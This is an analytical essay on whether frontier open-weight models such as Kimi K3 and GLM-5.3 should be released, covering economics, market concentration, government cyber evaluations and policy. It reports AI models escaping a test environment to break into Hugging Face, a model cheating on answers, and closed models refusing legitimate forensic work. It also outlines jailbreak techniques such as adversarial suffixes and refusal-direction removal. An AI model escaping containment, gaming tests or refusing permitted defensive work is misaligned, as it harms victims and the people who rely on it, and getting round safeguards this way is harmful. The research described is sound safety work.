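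From the start of the Max line in January 2025 until August 2026, Alibaba offered its best models only through its own services and published the weights of smaller ones. The small models attracted developers to Qwen, and anyone who wanted the strongest version had to pay Alibaba. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models across the Qwen family. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, since one company's automated systems can download the same model many times.

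Alibaba left some features of its paid Qwen3.8-Max out of the version it released for download. The paid version accepts images and video, but the downloadable one handles only text, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The same article reports that the download does not support the full million-token context, although Nvidia lists a context of up to a million tokens. A host therefore can't offer image input simply by downloading the weights. Qwen3.8-27B has neither limit, but it is much weaker, scoring 52 on Artificial Analysis' main index, compared with 58 for the paid Max.

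### Whether open release can pay for frontier training

The cost of training a frontier model depends partly on which expenses count as training. Grogan cites estimates of $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5, as well as a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of $5 billion to $10 billion per training run by 2025 or 2026. He contrasts these with DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million and concludes that spending the higher amounts was never technically necessary. But DeepSeek's figure covers only the rental value of the accelerators for the final run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't measure the cost of running a frontier laboratory.

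K3's published design allows a rough estimate of its final run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token:

> operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 104 billion active parameters takes about 6.2 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens. An H100 running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 433,000 hours, which would cost roughly $870,000 at $2 an hour. Even training on 50 trillion tokens, about three times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, would cost about $43 million.

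Moonshot's full cost is certainly much higher, because the estimate leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, later rounds of training, data and salaries. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of its released models. Moonshot may also pay more for compute than an American developer would.

*Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June 2026. That is about seven times the estimated cost of the final run, and K3 had not yet come out. But Moonshot has to pay to serve its customers, and it has relied heavily on investors. It raised more than $2 billion in May and hoped to raise another $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO,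 Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The May funding alone was nearly seven years of revenue at June's rate. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the plan to list in two cities partly to the company's need for cash.

Other Chinese developers of open-weight models also have growing revenue. LatePost's figures for 2026, with yuan converted at the rate implied in its article, are:

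| Developer | Revenue received | Annualised revenue in August |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | More than $800 million |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | Not given |

The annualised figures are ambiguous because, as Wallstreetcn notes, companies use the abbreviation ARR to mean either revenue from subscriptions that customers are likely to renew or all recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. If Z.ai means the second, it was earning about $133 million a month in August, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. That figure could reflect very fast growth or only a few good weeks.

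Even the lower figures show that a developer can publish strong weights and still sell a lot of access to its models, although revenue alone doesn't show whether those sales cover the cost of training. DeepSeek earned the least and used the most permissive licence, but the licence may not be the reason. A hedge fund backs DeepSeek, so it may be in less of a hurry to earn money.

Revenue sharing would help Moonshot because other companies would pay for the accelerators. Tencent's writers calculate that if cloud providers sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year, Moonshot would receive $200 million at a 20% share or $300 million at 30%. At 30%, sales of $143 million would cover the $43 million final run, while a research budget of $1 billion a year would require annual sales of more than $3.3 billion.

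Wallstreetcn also points out that Moonshot may not be able to keep charging 30%, because cloud providers can switch to a cheaper model that performs as well. Z.ai launched such a rival, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, 18 days after Moonshot published K3's weights. GLM-5.3 matched K3's score of 60 on Artificial Analysis' main index, and its licence does not require hosts to share revenue. To keep its bargaining power, Moonshot would have to keep releasing better models, each of which needs another round of training.

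So far, investors have paid for much of that training. LatePost reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in the funding round under way in September. Some of that rise reflects the recognition that open release brought, though K3 might have impressed investors as a closed model too. Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba can fund open models from their other businesses as long as the models help those businesses. Moonshot has to keep raising money from investors, at least until its own service and its agreements with hosts bring in enough to replace that funding.

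## The case for release: competition, customer control and outside scrutiny

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, 25 companies and other organisations urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The first version of their open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Reflection among its signatories. A later copy with the same text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270.

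Some of them sell chips (Nvidia, AMD, Intel), rent out computing capacity (Amazon, CoreWeave) or host open models (Fireworks, Together AI). Others sell security software (CrowdStrike) or mainly buy AI (Uber, Spotify). Most would gain if more companies ran open models, so their claims need independent evidence. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both depend on closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its chief executive replied that the company had never called for a ban. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the list.

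The signatories asked the government to widen access to compute for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and pursue unlawful copying of closed models through narrow rules that don't restrict ordinary distillation. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but did not say what evidence would justify a restriction. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

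### Prices when several hosts serve one model

The signatories' first argument is that open weights lower prices by making hosts compete as well as developers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices on OpenRouter up to December 2025. In the last month of their data, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had a single seller. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Their prices also changed about three times as often, and fell on average.

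That comparison is between different models, and benchmark scores may miss something buyers pay for. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead compared hosts of the same model, sending identical tasks to competing hosts of six open models. Prices differed by up to 8.8 times, and the more expensive hosts were consistently faster but no more accurate. On a short maths test, 11 hosts of one Llama model scored anywhere from 40% to 75%. One possible cause is that hosts can round the weights more coarsely to save memory. Many hosts advertise their precision, but two that advertise the same precision can still differ sharply in accuracy.

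Cheap offers exist, but buyers have to test them. In five of 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five points below the best one. A customer who picked the cheapest host that was accurate enough and reliably available typically paid half of what the most expensive one charged.

The argument is weaker for the largest models. Demirer and colleagues also counted 137 open models with only one host, and the six models He and colleagues tested are all much smaller than K3. K3's size and licence limit how many companies can host it, and at the end of July no host on OpenRouter charged less than Moonshot.

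Open models might also hold down the price of closed ones. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that they do this by giving customers a credible alternative, even if few switch. Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, as Demirer and colleagues found, and tend to launch the next one at about the same price. Any pressure from open models would therefore show up mostly as better models at the same price, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary technical progress.

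### Where the 88% figure comes from

In September 2026, Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection wrote for the World Economic Forum that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' API usage (requests from a company's own software to a hosted model). Kostanyan argued that this gives a handful of firms the power to set prices and terms for everyone else.

The figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, an annual report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Menlo asked about 500 American decision-makers what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each business and checked the results against published financial figures. According to a footnote, the shares approximate dollars spent, although the main text calls the 88% "usage".

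The difference between spending and usage matters because open models are cheap. The next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), reports that the three companies receive 95% of API spending, and that open models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

| Estimate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| Menlo, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 95% |
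| a16z survey, forecast for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% |

The last row is from a survey by a16z, a venture-capital firm that signed the letter. The Decoder reported the forecast. The two firms disagree widely about which company leads, but both find that three companies take about 90% of the money.

Prices explain nearly all of the gap between 4% and 19%. Menlo's average prices were about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. At those prices, open models with 19% of the tokens would receive 4.2% of the spending. Kostanyan's figure therefore fairly describes where the money went in 2025, but it understates how much companies now use open models.

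Economists often measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Menlo's market-share figures give about 2,800 for 2025 and 4,100 for 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), using data partly from OpenRouter, reports a three-year fall from 4,558 to 2,086, which is still above the threshold. Developers use OpenRouter to compare models, so its data probably show more competition than big companies' contracts do.

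More open releases would not necessarily spread the market among more developers. Menlo found that 61% of US enterprise spending on open models goes to Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to GLM, 7% to Llama and 3% to Qwen, which gives a concentration score of about 4,100. Few firms can pay for frontier training, and releasing the weights does not change that. But open weights do reduce the power that a large market share gives a developer. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, can't cut off a customer who already has K3's weights or stop that customer from moving to another host.

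Companies' ability to switch is also easy to overstate. The a16z survey found that 81% of companies use three or more families of models "in testing or production". But Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models through Microsoft's cloud sent more than 90% of their requests to one model. Customers of the payments company Ramp are still mostly buying closed models, according to Ramp data cited by Fortune (2026). The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, quotes a PwC engineer who saw plenty of interest from clients in August but no use "at scale".

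AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. At Menlo's average prices, and if open models' share of tokens matches their share of workloads, the change would cut AT&T's annual bill by more than a third, from about $7.8 million to $4.9 million. That saving is very little money for AT&T, so its real prices may be higher than Menlo's averages, or it may have other reasons to switch.

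### What a customer can keep

Kostanyan compares a closed model to renting and an open one to owning. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep using the same model after the developer raises its prices, retires the model or goes out of business. Users of closed models can lose access, as happened in the summer of 2026 when US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

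Rising bills are a more ordinary reason to want an alternative. In January 2026 the dating company Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year. By July it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million, and it has started sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models. A saved copy of an open-weight model protects Tinder if the developer raises prices, but the company still has to pay for every additional request, either by paying a host or by buying hardware.

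A company that has the weights can also fine-tune them, which means training them further on its own examples. A bank could use thousands of past complaints and the replies its staff approved, which would adjust the weights so that the model answers in a similar style. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they keep the resulting weights, so the customer loses the tuned model if the developer retires it. With an open model, the bank can keep its tuned version for as long as it likes.

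Only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, according to Menlo. Of those, 91% relied on an outside partner, so fewer than one in a hundred developers did it alone. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built on a Chinese open model and used infrastructure from Fireworks for part of the training. Cursor still benefits from controlling its weights, since it can take them to another supplier, but further training requires money and specialists even with outside help.

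Privacy depends on who runs the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that a company using its own hardware doesn't have to trust a developer's promises about confidential data, because the data never reaches the developer. A company that buys the same model from a host has to trust the host instead, and it gives up control over the version it uses. Researchers who repeated their measurements of hosts over 43 days found that some had left the market or become less accurate without any announcement.

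Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a model running inside a car or a rescue drone avoids network delays and outages. This is a good argument for releasing small models, but it has little bearing on a model as large as K3.

A saved copy also goes out of date. If the developer keeps its next version closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, the customer has to keep using an ageing model or switch to another developer's. Switching is easier for a company that has kept its fine-tuning examples, since it can use them to train the replacement, but it still has to pay for that training and test the new model before relying on it.

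The customer also usually can't check what went into the model, because developers rarely publish the data recipe, as Mozilla found. Without the training data, a hospital can't tell whether a medical model was trained on unreliable sources, or on questions from the test that led the hospital to choose it. Running its own tests on private questions is probably the best substitute, but those will only find problems that somebody thinks to test for.

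### Safety research that needed the weights

Some safety research requires measuring what happens inside a model or changing its weights. Outsiders can't do either with a closed model, though they can learn a lot by sending it questions.

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which tested whether adding a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request could make a model comply. Trying strings at random would have taken far too long, but with the weights of two small open models, the researchers could calculate which changes to the string were most likely to make the models begin with an agreeable answer such as "Sure, here is". They tried the most promising changes, kept the best one and repeated the process. This work on open models also exposed a weakness in closed models whose weights the researchers had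 never seen. The finished strings succeeded on roughly half of the test requests with GPT-4, but on only about 2% with Claude 2.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked inside the models themselves in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran harmful and harmless requests through 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and took the difference between the averages:

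> refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

They then removed this direction from the activations at every layer, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Refusal, which developers had worked hard to train into their models, depended on this one simple feature.

Neither team could have done this through an ordinary chatbot. The results support the letter's claim that open weights let outsiders find vulnerabilities. They also address Kostanyan's complaint that closed laboratories "grade their own work", at least for models whose weights outsiders can inspect. But the work is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable models than the strong one it provides for publishing some capable models, because both teams used models well below the frontier of their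 time. The case for releasing frontier weights has to rest on problems that appear only in the strongest models, and a developer could let selected researchers study those privately. However, the developer would then choose the researchers and could set conditions on what they publish.

Finding a flaw in a model also doesn't fix it. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, but a programmer can often fix software by correcting the faulty line and publishing a patch, and a model has no such line. Arditi and colleagues' discovery did not include a way to make refusal robust, and people can use the same technique to remove it. If the developer trains a better version, old copies keep the flaw until their owners replace them, and someone who wants the flaw has no reason to do so. The developer of a closed model can update it for every user at once, though outsiders may never learn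 what was wrong.

### Whether defenders need open models

The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Its supporters can cite an incident from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Its staff then turned to a compressed version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped them work out how the intrusion had happened.

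Kostanyan writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 "to deter the attack", but Brookings describes an investigation afterwards. The closed models were probably capable enough, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, but their safeguards were an obstacle. The developer of a closed model could remove that obstacle by giving verified security teams a version that refuses fewer requests, provided it could verify them quickly in an emergency. An open model was useful to Hugging Face because nobody had to approve its use.

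An attacker doesn't need approval either. Whether release helps defenders more than attackers depends on how each side would have managed without it, and one incident can't show that. A controlled experiment could partly answer the question. Researchers would set up many copies of the same company network and give the attacking team an open model in half of the trials and only closed models, with their usual safeguards, in the other half. They would vary the defenders' access in the same way, but in some trials would also give them a closed model with special permission for security work. If defenders with that permission did as well as those with open weights, the defensive case for release would be much weaker.

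Records of real attacks would show whether the results hold outside the laboratory. The most useful records would cover how often attackers relied on an open model to do something they could not have done otherwise, and how quickly companies found and fixed flaws before and after a major release. Small organisations should be counted separately, because a criminal needs to find only one company that has not applied a fix. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which AI Frontiers cites, concluded that AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders "remains unclear".

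### Permitting release by default

Brookings calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's AI leadership, but it doesn't compare this threat with others. It argues that dependence on a few closed providers would concentrate power and help those companies shape regulation in their favour. AI Frontiers makes a more detailed case that governments should allow powerful open models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It says governments should have evidence that makes them reasonably confident of that risk before they restrict anything.

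Part of the argument for release is that others besides a model's developer can prevent harm. Banks can block fraudulent payments, software companies can fix security flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can screen their customers. AI Frontiers also raises the concern that liability rules designed around closed models would unfairly burden open developers, who can't monitor or control what others do with the weights.

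One premise of the August 2025 article was that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That premise needs rechecking for each new generation of models, and AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated attacks are one such check.

Timing is the harder problem, because a developer who wrongly publishes a dangerous model can't take the weights back, while a government that wrongly delays a release by three months deprives the public of three months of benefits. Waiting for confident evidence of harm makes sense when a regulator can act on that evidence, but AI Frontiers itself concedes that withdrawing an open model may be impossible. The evidence therefore has to come before publication, though this doesn't justify restricting every release.

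AI Frontiers partly accepts this. It proposes that governments, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as AISI, and document their reasons for publishing. Z.ai did something like the first of these when it spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with outside partners before releasing it. The proposal does not specify who could stop a release if the tests went badly.

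## The case against release: misuse and the impossibility of recall

Nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once they are published, so anyone who wants to stop a release has to act beforehand. This increasingly worries critics of open release as open-weight models get better at breaking into computers.

### What a developer gives up

AISI warns that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban accounts, fix safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model.

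Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. The screening and monitoring presumably run on Z.ai's own servers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The training is built into the weights, but people who have downloaded a model can remove such safeguards.

Monitoring catches some attackers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The group had presented the attack to the model as defensive security testing, and the model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions still succeeded, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. But if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have seen nothing, and only the victims and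 their security companies could have noticed the attack.

Companies that host open-weight models can still monitor their customers, which gives some protection with a model as large as K3, because few criminals could run it at home. But criminals could rent the hardware by the hour, or buy access from a host that doesn't monitor its customers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects an underground market in such hosting, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords.

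A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer can enforce it only after finding out about a violation. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this. They also cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. For example, a bank could unknowingly weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on old customer complaints.

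### What two governments found when they tested Kimi K3

Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested how well Moonshot AI's K3 could attack computers. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights.

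ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the scoring gives credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target.

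K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, scored 24%. But K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running the attacker's own code, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. K3's 32% therefore reflects a lot of partial progress and does not mean that it could take control of a third of the targets.

The other test used the simulated company network that AISI had used on GLM-5.2, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest closed models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

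These results have several limits. The testers gave K3 initial access to the network, which had a route deliberately built into it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate on this network could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

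The testers also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the most those models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal, K3 was therefore closer in usefulness to the closed models than the scores suggest, and on some tasks it may have been more useful.

A one-in-ten success rate is also less reassuring when nobody can ban the user. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

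### GLM-5.3 and the months after

K3 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity for only about a month, until GLM-5.3 came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

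| Model | Weights published | ExploitBench score | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Never | 57% | CAISI |

Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, two weeks before the joint assessment, put that model at 21%. Even so, the jump to GLM-5.3 is far too large to be explained by differences between testers.

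Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 and their own company's Mythos Preview can both build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

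GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had completed any of the company's scenarios by the end of 2025.

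Irregular also found that memorised code may inflate some of the scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. The model might do worse on private software it had never seen. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, and V8's code is also public, so ExploitBench may overstate the ability of both open and closed models.

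By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert considers this evidence against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of an immediate wave, but it's weak evidence about attacks that are slower or harder to detect. Investigators can often recover an attacker's tools without learning which model wrote them, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months.

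### Evidence on biological risk

The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted as a failure of the safeguards.

The nonprofit SaferAI also assessed ability, and it put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build exploits when the request didn't sound malicious, so the wording of the tasks may explain most of the difference between the two results.

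UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found by December 2025 that models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's written tests when the developer turned off content filtering. If open-weight models stay a few months behind closed ones, people will soon be able to download models with similar knowledge.

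But building a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as knowledge. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still describes the gap between what AI can compute and what people can carry out in a laboratory as "a significant constraint". A trial could measure how much a model would help an untrained person close that gap, which written tests can't do. It would give some novices a model and others only the internet, then have both groups do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

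Biological misuse could do much more harm than most cyberattacks, so even a small probability of it matters more. A company can restore its computers from backups, but a vaccine takes months or years to develop, produce and distribute. Publishing a model and waiting to see whether someone uses it to cause biological harm would therefore be a very bad way to test whether release was safe.

### Anthropic's position

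On 27 July, the day K3's weights came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the open letter. He denied accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Reports suggested that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Amodei argued that this would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing the models.

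Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to that fear. The misuse of powerful models is the second concern, and here Amodei thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones. Anthropic supports three measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling.
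2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei answers the accusation about a ban in his reply, but Anthropic would still benefit from all of these measures. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors. Testing would apply to Anthropic too, but a closed developer can reduce the risk by adding filters and monitoring. An open-weight developer would have to show that its model was safe even after someone had removed the safeguards. This burden is heavier, but it reflects a real difference in risk. The letter's signatories also had money at stake, so looking at each side's interests doesn't show which is right.

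The two sides disagree most about who benefits from wide access. The letter presents it as a help to defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favor attackers, especially in biology. He wants tests to settle the question but concedes that they would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because a pandemic would harm it too.

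### Marginal risk

A dangerous capability is not enough to show that a particular release is harmful. Criminals may already have another model that does the same thing, or they may manage well without one. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds:

> marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals try to break into 1,000 poorly defended networks a month and succeed 20 times using the best open-weight model they have. A developer is considering publishing a stronger model that would let them succeed 100 times. Closed models are just as capable as the stronger model, but their safeguards and monitoring make them nearly useless to these criminals. Publication would therefore add 80 break-ins a month. If another company had just published a model that let them succeed 95 times, the same release would add only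 five.

The lag behind closed models matters as well, because it gives defenders time. Suppose defenders have been using a closed model of equal strength since it came out, and each month they secure 15% of the networks that are still vulnerable. After one month 85% remain vulnerable, and after six months only 38% do. All the numbers of break-ins fall in proportion:

| Break-ins with the best existing open model, before any fixes | Lag behind closed models | Monthly break-ins without the release | Monthly break-ins with it | Added by the release |
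|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 17 | 85 | 68 |
| 20 | 6 months | 8 | 38 | 30 |
| 95 | 1 month | 81 | 85 | 4 |
| 95 | 6 months | 36 | 38 | 2 |

The model is the same in every row, but publishing it does the most harm when it is far ahead of other open-weight models and only slightly behind closed ones.

Price can also change the result, because the table assumes a fixed number of attempts. AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated network cost $85 with two versions of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the new model were so cheap that criminals doubled their attempts, the release in the bottom row would add about 40 break-ins a month instead of two.

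Defenders had some time to prepare before GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview from April, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But people still have to fix the flaws, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding them faster than organisations can patch them. They also point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Many small companies would have those weaknesses however much warning they got.

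Saxe argued in June that the marginal risk from GLM-5.2 could easily be greater than that from Mythos, a stronger model, because Anthropic controlled who used Mythos while anyone could run GLM-5.2 unobserved. This is plausible, although the lack of publicly known attacks by October suggests that criminals were slower to adopt such models than Saxe expected.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss a large total increase. If 16 releases raise the number of break-ins from 20 to 100 in equal steps, each adds only five, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Moonshot could have said so about K3, since anyone waiting for a better open-weight model for hacking got GLM-5.3 a month later. A regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit on what any published model may do, or it might never find a reason to stop a release.

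Measuring the harm is difficult too. The US standards agency NIST has published draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Until testers agree on a method, developers and regulators can reach different estimates of what releasing the same model would add.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. Less capable models could be fully open, while access to more capable ones would depend on evidence that the risks are manageable. The developer could present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument in which test results support each claim about the model's safety. Government institutes such as AISI would set the risk thresholds and testing methods.

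In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model, a simple form of tiered release. The partners, who included universities and Chinese security companies, found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews. Two weeks is probably too short for maintainers to fix that many flaws and for users to install the updates. OpenAI and Anthropic instead limit the use of their most capable models for security work to registered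 organisations, and have set no end date for the restriction, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

The proposal would bind a foreign developer only if the developer's government adopted it or the developer volunteered. Özcan and colleagues would like formal international standards but expect them to take too long, so they suggest that the institutes begin with shared thresholds. Such standards could still put some pressure on developers abroad if large customers or hosts refused models without a safety case.

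### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties if the weights and basic information about the model are public, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary.

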